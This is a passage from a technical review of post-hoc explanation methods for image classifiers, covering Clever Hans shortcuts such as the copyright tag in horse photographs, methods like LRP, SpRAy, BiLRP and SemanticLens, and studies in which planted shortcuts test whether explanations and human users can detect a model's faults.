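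The randomisation check rules out a map that redraws the edges of the photograph regardless of what the network has learned. It can't establish that the map is correct, since a map of random noise would also pass. The deletion result is stronger evidence because it comes from the trained network. It supports the claim that covering the highlighted region lowers the score more than covering other regions, at least with the filler the researchers chose. That is a reasonable answer to whether the score depends more on the hand or the classroom.

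A heatmap on the hand does not show what about the hand matters. When Ahmed and Syfullah kept 6 of the 36 signers out of the training data and tested the network on them, its accuracy was only 85.18 per cent. The network may have partly learned the hands of particular people, or 30 signers may have been too few to learn from. A heatmap on the hand and a steep deletion curve are consistent with both explanations. Neither the randomisation test nor the pixel-removal test measures whether seeing the map helps a person predict the network's next mistake.

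## Explanations that exposed real shortcuts

The best argument for post-hoc explanations is that they have uncovered faults in models with excellent test scores, including faults that nobody suspected. Maps can help in this way even if some are unfaithful, because engineers can test the suspicions a map raises by editing the image. If the model's score then changes, the evidence for the fault comes from the edit.

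### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, trained first on ImageNet and then adjusted to the 20 classes. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in several areas of the image and applies a linear model to the summary. They were almost equally good at finding horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the horse photographs above the others) of 81.6 per cent for the network and 80.5 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier.

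The network's heatmaps were bright on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were often brightest on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

To test whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They then added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". The second edit is more convincing because an odd-looking patch might lower a score, but there is no particular reason it would make the classifier label a car "horse". Across the test photographs, the Fisher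 vector classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without one.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. As with the cow classifier, the test scores did not reveal the problem. Someone looking through the photographs is also unlikely to notice it, because people look at the horse. Comparing the two classifiers' scores class by class did not reveal it either. The scores differed most for birds, dogs and sheep, although the classifiers' strategies differed most for horses.

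### Passing the score back through the network

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network to the pixels. Each neuron divides the amount it has received, its relevance, among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

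Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, typically its activation times the weight of the connection. The shares add up to one, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and receives contributions of 0.6 from a neuron that responds to the tag and 0.2 from one that responds to legs. Those two neurons then get relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. If the contributions are instead 1.0 and −0.9, their sum is only 0.1, and the rule assigns relevances of 8 and −7.2. These still add up to 0.8, but a tiny change in either contribution would change them greatly. One variant of the rule therefore adds a small constant to the denominator. Another divides the relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. With the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues chose for their network, this second variant gives 1.6 and −0.8 for the contributions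 of 1.0 and −0.9.

The Fisher vector classifier required another rule at the lowest level, which spreads relevance evenly over the area that a local pattern comes from. The total stays correct even though this rule ignores what the individual pixels contain, so a correct total is not evidence that a map has assigned the score to the right pixels. Some of the difference between the two classifiers' maps may also come from the different rules used to produce them, although the edited photographs settle this question for the tag.

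### Clustering the maps of a whole class

Looking at maps one by one takes a long time, and it is easy to miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to group all the maps of a class. They shrank each map to 20 by 20 cells and linked it to the maps it most resembled. If $W$ is a matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked maps and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links each map has, the eigenvalues of

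$$L = D - W$$

show how the maps cluster. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For instance, four maps linked in two separate pairs have the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. If one more link joins the pairs into a chain, they become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, with only a single zero. Maps of real photographs rarely separate completely, so the sign of distinct clusters is a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$ so that they could compare classes of different sizes. The computer does the sorting, but a person still has to look at the clusters and work out what they mean.

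The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps fell into four clusters. One contained maps of horses with riders, and another maps of hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two showed the tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag. The network's horse maps formed a single group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag, so the horse example only showed that SpRAy could find it again. In the aeroplane maps, SpRAy found a shortcut they hadn't known about. The network needed square images, so the researchers had scaled down each photograph and filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at its edge. In photographs of planes in flight, this produced plain blue strips at the top and bottom. SpRAy separated out a small cluster of aeroplane maps that were bright on those strips, a pattern the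 researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then altered the strips in other ways. Mirroring the photograph, cropping it to a square and using a random colour all lowered the average aeroplane score, but random noise lowered it most and sky blue least. The noise result is weak evidence on its own because noise is an unfamiliar filler. However, plain strips of a suitable colour also raised the aeroplane score of photographs without any aeroplane, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network therefore used the strips, although Lapuschkin and colleagues note that it did not mainly depend on them.

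SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it is best at finding shortcuts that recur in the same place. The tag probably produced two clusters because the shape of the photograph affects where the tag ends up in the shrunken map. A tag in random positions might not form a cluster, and neither would the yellow tint described at the beginning, which has no position.

### Shortcuts that many models inherit

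Many developers now train a small classifier on the output of a foundation model instead of training a vision model from scratch. A foundation model is a large general-purpose network that turns an image into a list of numbers. It has often been trained without task labels, for example by matching images with captions. If it relies on a shortcut, every classifier built on it may inherit that shortcut.

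Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such faults before choosing a task. They explained why a foundation model treats two images as similar. The similarity is the sum of products $\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$, where $\Phi_k$ is the $k$-th number in the list. Their method, BiLRP, computes an LRP map of each $\Phi_k$ for both images and multiplies the two maps:

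$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

The result is a score for every pair of regions, one from each image. These scores can show, for instance, that the model treats two photographs as similar because both have writing in a corner.

An explanation of PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model, showed that the similarity it found between chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19 came largely from text printed on the images. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 per cent overall, but only 75.2 per cent on X-rays from one of the two data sources. It also raised false alarms for 10 of the 25 COVID-negative images from that source (40 per cent). The other source contained only negative cases, so the classifier may have recognised them by anything typical of that source. The comparison therefore shows a serious weakness but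 doesn't isolate the printed text as its cause.

The tests on ordinary photographs are better controlled. BiLRP maps indicated that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, partly judged rubbish trucks by a logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching altered versions of the same picture, did not use the logo. In photographs of fish, all three models responded to the people holding or accompanying the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues put a logo on every truck picture so that the logo no longer indicated the class. For the fish, they kept only photographs with people and rebalanced the classes. The table also includes two systems that detect manufacturing defects. Their scores combine false alarms and missed defects, and 1 is perfect.

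| Model and task | Suspected shortcut | Original test | Changed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | Logo | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Ordinary supervised network, trucks | None | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| SimCLR, fish | People | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, fish | People | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary supervised network, fish | None | 86.2% | 84.2% |
| D2Neighbors, defects | Very fine detail | 0.92 | 0.80 |
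| PatchCore, defects | Very fine detail | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The logo result is the clearest, because the images differ only in the logo and the supervised network was almost unaffected. The fish result is less clear, because a photograph with a person in it may be harder for other reasons, such as a smaller fish, and the supervised network also lost two percentage points. Even so, Barlow Twins lost almost four times as much.

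D2Neighbors compares a product photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of faultless products. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but some of the score came from the background. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore added a step that converts the image into coarse and fine patterns and back, which leaves the prediction unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to the patterns. The background contribution came mostly from very fine detail. When they switched to a resizing method that smooths out fine detail, which most people would consider an improvement, the share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 per cent.

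They tested the diagnosis further by trying to repair the models, which should not have helped if text and fine detail had been irrelevant. When they removed the internal feature maps of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy with a logo on every truck rose from 80.5 back up to 85.0 per cent. After the resizing change, blurring the input of D2Neighbors raised its score from 0.80 to 0.93.

Researchers can also be too quick to diagnose a Clever Hans effect from heatmaps alone. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) defines a "Clever Hans score" as detection accuracy minus the overlap between the heatmap and the defect that people marked. One detector had a detection accuracy of 96.4 on toothbrushes and a Clever Hans score of 76.0, so the overlap was only about 20. The low overlap counts entirely against the detector, although an unfaithful heatmap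 of a sound detector would produce the same score.

### Searching a network by meaning

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to search the network's components instead of its heatmaps. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly and uses a version of LRP to crop them to the part that matters to that neuron. A second model such as CLIP converts each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron. CLIP converts text into the same kind of vector, so an engineer can type "watermark" and get the neurons whose vectors are closest to that word's. Relevance scores show how much each neuron contributed to a given prediction.

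For an audit, the engineer writes one list of valid concepts and another of suspected shortcuts. The shortcut score of neuron $k$, whose vector is $\vartheta_k$, is

$$a_k = \max_{s}\,\big[\cos(\vartheta_s, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_\varnothing, \vartheta_k)\big],$$

where $s$ runs through the list of shortcuts and $\vartheta_\varnothing$ is the vector of an empty text. A neuron with a similarity of 0.31 to "ruler" and 0.20 to the empty text would score 0.11 if no other shortcut came closer. Neurons that match neither list require a closer look, because they may contain something the engineer hasn't thought of. In an ImageNet classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people among those that contributed to the label "ox".

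To see whether this mattered, they generated pictures containing these things but no ox. With just one of the three, the classifier's ox scores were still easy to tell apart from its scores for real ox photographs. With all three together, "ox" was among its top five answers for more than half of the pictures. So each suspected shortcut was weak on its own, which the list of neurons could not have shown.

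The medical example in SemanticLens is a classifier that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. Dermatologists look for signs such as asymmetry, a ragged border and unusual colours. SemanticLens found neurons for some of these signs, and also for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. The plaster and red-skin neurons contributed strongly to the answer "other", and the ruler neurons contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

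Dreyer and colleagues then switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the model's second-to-last layer. Separately, they retrained the model after removing photographs with these artefacts and adding artificial artefacts at random to the rest. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean photographs. To test whether artefacts still affected the model, they pasted rulers and plasters from real photographs onto clean ones or tinted the images red. The model without the 40 neurons was still highly sensitive to these changes, and its accuracy on harmless or other non-melanoma cases fell by more than 20 per cent with the tint. Only retraining reduced this sensitivity substantially.

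This confirms that the artefacts can affect the model, but it is evidence against those 40 neurons being the main route. The information probably also reached the output through neurons that the search had not labelled. The direction of the tint effect is also puzzling, because if red skin counts towards "other", a red tint should make non-melanoma cases easier to classify. The tint may also have changed the colour of the lesion itself, which is a legitimate sign of melanoma. Either way, the relevance scores predicted the results poorly.

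### Do the features deserve their names?

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help. They rewrite a network's internal activity $x$ as a long list of features $z$, most of them zero for any given image, and then reconstruct the activity from that list:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top (x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b$$

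Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, so a feature may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, checked this for features from CLIP and DINOv2, another foundation model. They started with photographs labelled by people with attributes such as "striped belly", and looked for features that were active on the same photographs. They also allowed small groups of features to match an attribute, since one concept may be spread over several features. Suppose four of eight birds have striped bellies. A feature active on only two of these birds has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.67. Adding a second feature that is active on a third striped bird and one plain bird raises the score to 0.75.

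A feature can match a label well and still be misleading. For example, if striped birds tend to appear in the same kind of landscape, a feature matched to stripes may actually respond to the landscape. Klotz and colleagues created pairs of pictures that differ in only one attribute, and checked whether the matched features switched on when the attribute appeared and off when it disappeared. With more features to choose from, the match with the labels improved but the response to these edits tended to get worse, so they recommend autoencoders of moderate size. They also ran the matching on untrained autoencoders and subtracted the result, because some features in a long enough random list will match labels by chance.

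A name based on labels is another hypothesis, which the edited pairs can confirm or refute. The approach only works for annotated attributes, so it could not have named the copyright tag on the horse photographs, which nobody had annotated.

### The searches that found nothing

*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026) reviews shortcuts in many fields and includes a table that lists each shortcut with the problem it caused. The table's format leaves out searches that found nothing. If one search in twenty succeeded and researchers published only the successes, the literature would look much as it does now, so nobody can estimate the success rate from published discoveries alone.

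Lapuschkin and colleagues screened all 20 classes for both classifiers and showed the eigenvalues for each, which shows that most classes had no unusual clusters. Kauffmann and colleagues report that SimCLR and Barlow Twins did not rely on the logo, but they studied only two groups of ImageNet classes and, of 15 product categories, only the five in which D2Neighbors had done well. Dreyer and colleagues audited 26 further ImageNet classes and found neurons for shortcuts or background in every one. Some of the background neurons may be harmless, however, and a test like the one with the ox pictures is needed to find out which.

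A search that finds no shortcut is also hard to interpret, because the model may have none or the method may have missed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found nothing when they first looked through the aeroplane maps, and they know they missed a shortcut only because a second method found it. These problems matter little to a developer who has already found and fixed a fault, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to declare a model free of shortcuts. To find out how often a method misses shortcuts, researchers need to test it on models in which they have planted some themselves, as in the controlled tests.

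## Planted shortcuts that users were not told about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image classifiers to test whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know about them. In the motivating example, an engineer receives a finished classifier that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The classifier relies on a hospital tag in the images, and she has no reason to suspect this.

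The researchers used X-rays of children's hands in five age groups, X-rays of knees with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three shortcuts: a tag with the letters MGH, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They added each shortcut to the training images of one class, such as all the hands of children before puberty, and trained a small network or a ResNet-50 on the altered dataset. They trained five models of each kind from different random starting weights.

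### Checking that the model learned the shortcut

A network might ignore a planted tag, so Adebayo and colleagues measured its reliance with a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the shortcut and that the model did not assign to the shortcut's class $j$. Then they added the shortcut $c$ and counted how many images switched to $j$:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

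If the model places 160 hands in age groups other than "pre-puberty" and adding the tag changes its prediction to "pre-puberty" for 144 of them, the score is 144/160, or 0.9. A model with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. A model with a score of 0.5 would belong to neither group, so the study compares extreme cases.

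To define the measures, let $E_s$ and $E_n$ be the explanations of a spurious and a normal model. Let $x$ be an image without the shortcut, $x'$ the same image with it, and $G$ a map that highlights the shortcut and nothing else. With $S$ for similarity, the four measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{K-SSD} &= S\big(E_s(x'),\,G\big), & \text{CCM} &= S\big(E_s(x),\,E_n(x)\big),\\
\text{FAM} &= S\big(E_n(x'),\,E_s(x')\big), & \text{FAM-GT} &= S\big(E_n(x'),\,G\big).
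\end{aligned}$$

Known-signal detection (K-SSD) covers the case where an engineer already suspects the tag and inspects tagged images. A high value means that the maps highlight the tag. The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) covers the case where the engineer has only clean images. Its name is confusing, because a high value means that the faulty model's maps give no cause for concern, since they look like a normal model's. The false alarm measure (FAM) is high when the two models' maps of tagged images look alike, and FAM-GT is high when the normal model's map resembles the tag-only map.

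The map $G$ is partly an assumption. A high spurious score shows that adding the tag is enough to change the answer, but the model may still use the hand when the hand and the tag indicate the same age group. If it does, a correct map would also show some of the hand.

### The maps of tag and blur

For attribution maps, Adebayo and colleagues measure similarity with SSIM, the patch-by-patch index used in the randomisation tests. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays.

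| Measure | Shortcut | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| K-SSD | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| CCM | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| CCM | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| FAM | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| FAM | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| FAM-GT | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

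An engineer who knows about the tag and tests a tagged image will probably see the tag in the map. The blur is much harder to see, even for someone who knows to look for it.

The false alarms are worse than the table suggests. On the dog photographs, gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the tag-only map for a normal classifier, but only 0.71 for the classifier that relied on the tag. A bright tag in a gradient map therefore seems to give the engineer almost no evidence about whether the model uses it. One possible cause is the tag's sharp edges, since gradient maps can pick up edges regardless of what the network has learned.

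The similarity measure, SSIM, may also account for some of the gap between tag and blur. SSIM gives a perfect match wherever two maps are both black, and the correct map for the tag is black almost everywhere, so a mostly dark map would score well even if it missed the tag. The correct map for the blur covers the whole background, so a dark map scores badly. An appendix table, which uses another label for its measure, also gives similarities to the correct map of 0.49 to 0.92 for hand classifiers with the blur, which is hard to reconcile with 0.13 to 0.21. The failure on blur is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

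### The missing comparison between two normal models

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that an engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut and sees only clean images gets no warning from the maps. Their CCM values don't support this well. When the shortcut is a tag, the values for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are between 0.32 and 0.42 across all three datasets. By the paper's rule of thumb, this is weak similarity, so the faulty model's maps did differ from the normal model's. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, fits the claim, and it also tends to produce similar maps for trained and random networks.

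Interpreting a value of 0.37 requires knowing how similar the maps of two normal models are. If two normal models with different starting weights also reach only 0.37, the tag has made no visible difference and the conclusion stands. If they reach 0.8, the tag has changed the maps a great deal. Adebayo and colleagues had five models of each kind and could have made this comparison, but they don't report it. Even a large difference would not help the engineer much, since she has only one model and would have to see that its map looks wrong without comparing it to another.

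Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) used artificial explanations to demonstrate the problem in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. Heatmaps of pure noise got a CCM of 0.996, slightly higher than the 0.991 of heatmaps they had designed to be ideal. By contrast, Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity of almost zero between random images. The two groups probably scaled their maps differently. If the values in two maps are tiny compared with the constant in the SSIM formula, the maps score as nearly identical whatever they show. CCM values from different papers are therefore not comparable, and a single value is hard to interpret.

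Cardozo and colleagues proposed a measure with a fixed baseline, the 0.5 accuracy expected from guessing. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on computer-drawn shapes, all with different starting weights. They then trained a second classifier on explanations from 140 of these models to predict whether a single explanation came from a faulty or a normal model, and tested it on explanations from the other 60. With Integrated Gradients and a small square as the shortcut, the classifier's accuracy on clean images from the square's class was 0.84 in one dataset and 1.00 in another. On clean images from the other classes, it was 0.59 and 1.00, respectively.

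A shortcut can leave a trace in maps of clean images that differences in starting weights don't explain, but it is unclear whether anyone could use that trace. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps from unaffected classes that a person might recognise, and their classifier had the advantage of 140 labelled models, half of them with the shortcut it was meant to detect. The classifier may also have relied on something uninformative, such as the overall brightness of the maps.

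*Introduction to Computer Vision* gives an example that is more encouraging for human users. A classifier was trained to tell cars from cats, and the car photographs in its training set had a small white square in the top left corner. On photographs without the square, the Grad-CAM map peaked in that corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a gradient-based saliency map. An engineer who repeatedly saw the map highlight an empty corner would have good reason to be suspicious. However, this is an easy case because the square was always in the same place.

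### Testing concepts and ranking training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce a map. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, such as the tag, and others that don't. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations $h$ in one layer of the network, and its weights form the concept vector $v$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is

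$$\nabla_h f_k(h)\cdot v.$$

With two units, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is $0.30 - 0.16 = 0.14$. A small step in the direction of "more tag" would therefore raise the class score. The usual TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive.

For the hands, the legitimate concepts were six regions that a radiologist inspects, including the wrist and the finger joints. The scores of the faulty and the normal model differed significantly when the tag or the stripes were among the concepts, but not when the blur was. They also didn't differ significantly when only the six medical concepts were tested, and the paper concludes that TCAV can't detect a shortcut that nobody tests for. That conclusion is reasonable, but a non-significant test on six concepts is weak evidence that the scores were the same.

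A concept vector can also capture features that merely occur alongside the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that the linear classifiers behind these vectors often separate the images accurately while relying on such features. A vector for "tag" might partly represent the dark corner where tags usually appear.

A related method, ACE, proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and clustering them. In a side experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the images and was ineffective on the stripes and the blur.

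Influence functions look for an explanation in the training data. They estimate how the loss on a test image $x_t$, a measure of the model's error, would change if a training image $x_i$ counted slightly more:

$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

The gradients are taken with respect to the network's weights $\theta$, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which describe its curvature. In a model with a single weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and a curvature of 6 give an influence of −1, so more emphasis on the training image would lower the error on the test image. Because these estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues computed them on a linear model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. The ranking therefore explains the linear model, and it applies to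 the network only to the extent that the linear model imitates it well.

For tagged test images, the faulty model's most influential training images included more tagged ones than a normal model's. To see this, the engineer has to choose a tagged test image and notice what the influential training images have in common. Someone who checks only whether those images belong to the correct class may even be reassured, because the share that did was higher in the faulty models.

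### What 200 participants recommended

In the user study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the field. One group was told explicitly about possible spurious signals, while the other, "blinded" group was not. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings, with an asterisk marking results reported as statistically significant.

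| Explanation | Blinded: normal model | Blinded: faulty model | Informed: normal model | Informed: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for blinded participants, but that depends on what "effective" means. Blinded participants with an explanation gave the faulty model a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. Influential images made people more sceptical of both models, so their lower rating of the faulty one is not evidence that they diagnosed the fault. SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the normal model higher than the faulty one, as they should, which shows more doubt about the faulty model but not rejection. A 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that received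 such a recommendation might well use the model.

Only TCAV users who had been informed about possible shortcuts gave a median rating below the midpoint. Informed SmoothGrad users gave the same medians as the blinded group, although the SmoothGrad maps of the faulty dog classifiers had a similarity of 0.76 to the tag-only map. A good K-SSD score therefore doesn't guarantee that people will act on the map. However, medians on a five-point scale are a coarse summary. Informed participants who saw only predictions preferred the faulty model, 4 to 3, which is more likely noise or guesswork than insight.

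*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier paper by the same group, reported a similar outcome. The researchers placed all the birds in front of skies and all the dogs in front of bamboo. Participants varied widely in their ratings of a model with this kind of fault, and they rejected it less clearly than they did models with other faults.

The control condition could have been stronger. An explanation method should outperform sorted example images before anyone credits it with finding a shortcut. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) describes such a baseline, which uses no explanation method and arranges images in a grid according to the model's output so that users can look for patterns themselves. *Two4Two* (2021) planted a colour bias and a rotation bias in pictures of abstract animals and gave 30 people a simple baseline made of examples. Of these participants,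 43 per cent noticed the colour bias and 47 per cent noticed the rotation bias, but they had more help than a blinded engineer because they judged whether particular features mattered.

### Designs that force the model to use a feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, objected to the ground truth used in 2020. They found that a model could classify that experiment's birds and dogs accurately from the background alone, from the animal alone, or from both. A map that highlighted the dog might therefore have been correct. The spurious score of 2022 partly addresses this objection because it checks that the model responds to the shortcut.

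Zhou and colleagues went further and made the real features useless. In a task with two bird species, they kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so a model that ignores the planted feature can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is chance level at $r = 0.5$. They then altered the images that had one of the two new labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of the picture. Any model with more than 95 per cent accuracy must rely almost entirely on the alteration. They measured the share of the total attribution that fell inside the altered region, which avoids the problem that black areas cause for SSIM.

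This share should have been close to 100 per cent. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A map with evenly spread attribution would have scored 40 per cent. The methods did better when a watermark was present than when its absence led the model to choose the other species, as with the missing grass in the beach photograph. For most methods and alterations, more accurate models did not have consistently better maps, even though they must have relied more on the planted feature.

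This certainty makes the test less realistic, because in practice a tag competes with real signs of disease. Zhou and colleagues still recommend that, before explaining an ordinary model, engineers train one that is certain to use a known feature and do a "dry run" of the explanation method on it.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) requires less knowledge of the model. The benchmark compares pairs of models and pairs of inputs, and the researcher needs to know only in which of the two a feature should matter more. Some widely used methods still gave too much importance to the wrong features.

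*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses synthetic images of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can render any bird without one of these parts. The training images include such incomplete birds, which removes a main objection to deletion tests, that they show the network unfamiliar images. The paper treats the drop in the class score when a part is removed as that part's true importance, so a good explanation should rank the parts by the size of this drop.

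All 24 combinations of model and explanation method that Hesse and colleagues tested were weak at showing which areas mattered most, though the methods tended to find the important ones. Like other single-deletion tests, this one assumes that each part acts independently, which Hesse and colleagues say may not be true of the real model. Their FunnyBirds dataset also has no hidden shortcut for a user to discover.

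### Attempts on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the blinded study with models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still plant shortcuts, but usually in experiments where participants know what to look for or the test is designed around the known shortcut. *DEXTER* (2025) presents a system that writes reports on a classifier's biases. The researchers trained classifiers with and without an added gender bias and asked 100 crowd workers how well the reports reflected whether bias was present, so the workers knew what kind of fault to look for. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines influential training images with pixel maps, and its tests include a vision transformer. To check whether the method finds a planted patch, the researchers apply it to photographs of ships that contain the patch, as in K-SSD.

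*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) varies how strongly the shortcut correlates with the class, which the 2022 design did not do. It places pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and uses both a convolutional network and a transformer. However, it studies a method for training models with explanations, not whether users can find the fault.

Repeating the original study on current foundation models could fail at the first step. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) used a dataset in which water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. Its three models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the shortcut, and the paper does not explain why. Anyone showing such models to blinded participants would first have to compute the models' spurious scores, and might find none above 0.85.

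## What people learn from explanations and how they rate them

Researchers can test whether a map teaches people anything about a model by asking them to predict the model's output on new images, a method called forward simulation. Asking people whether an explanation seems clear or trustworthy is quicker, but their answers often don't match how well they predict the output.

### Predicting the model without a map

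In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a forward simulation experiment with 1,150 people from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or a test question whose answer was still available on the screen, which left 723 people across three tasks.

Each person worked on one task in three sessions. In each session, they studied five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. A baseline group saw only the images and answers. Six other groups also saw attribution maps of the study images, made with a different method for each group. The study images stayed available during the test so that nobody had to memorise them, but the new images had no maps.

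Colin and colleagues withheld the maps at this stage because a map can reveal the classifier's answer. Suppose a method painted the left half of the image red whenever the classifier answered "husky" and the right half whenever it answered "wolf". Anyone who noticed this could predict every answer from the map without learning anything about how the classifier works. Without the map, people have to apply whatever rule they learned from the study images. An engineer judging whether a classifier will fail in a new setting is in the same position.

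An eighth group, the control, saw maps of what stands out to the human eye, computed from the image without using the classifier. Colourful maps might make people study the images more carefully, which would improve their predictions even if the maps were worthless. If the control maps had helped as much as the others, the benefit would not have come from information about the model.

Colin and colleagues measured usefulness as a ratio. For session $k$ it is

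$$U_k = \frac{\text{share of correct predictions after studying maps}}{\text{share of correct predictions in the baseline group}}.$$

A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. A ratio of 1 means the maps made no difference.

In the first task, an Inception network had to tell huskies from wolves. Colin and colleagues had trained it on a biased set of photographs, so it relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass. In the three sessions, the Grad-CAM group predicted 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of its answers correctly, compared with 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent in the baseline group. The average ratio is

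$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{77.6}{55.7}+\frac{85.7}{66.2}+\frac{84.1}{62.9}\right) = \frac{1.39+1.29+1.34}{3} = 1.34.$$

The paper defines the overall score as an area under a curve, but the published values match this simple average. The Grad-CAM group got about 18 of every 100 predictions wrong, and the baseline group about 38.

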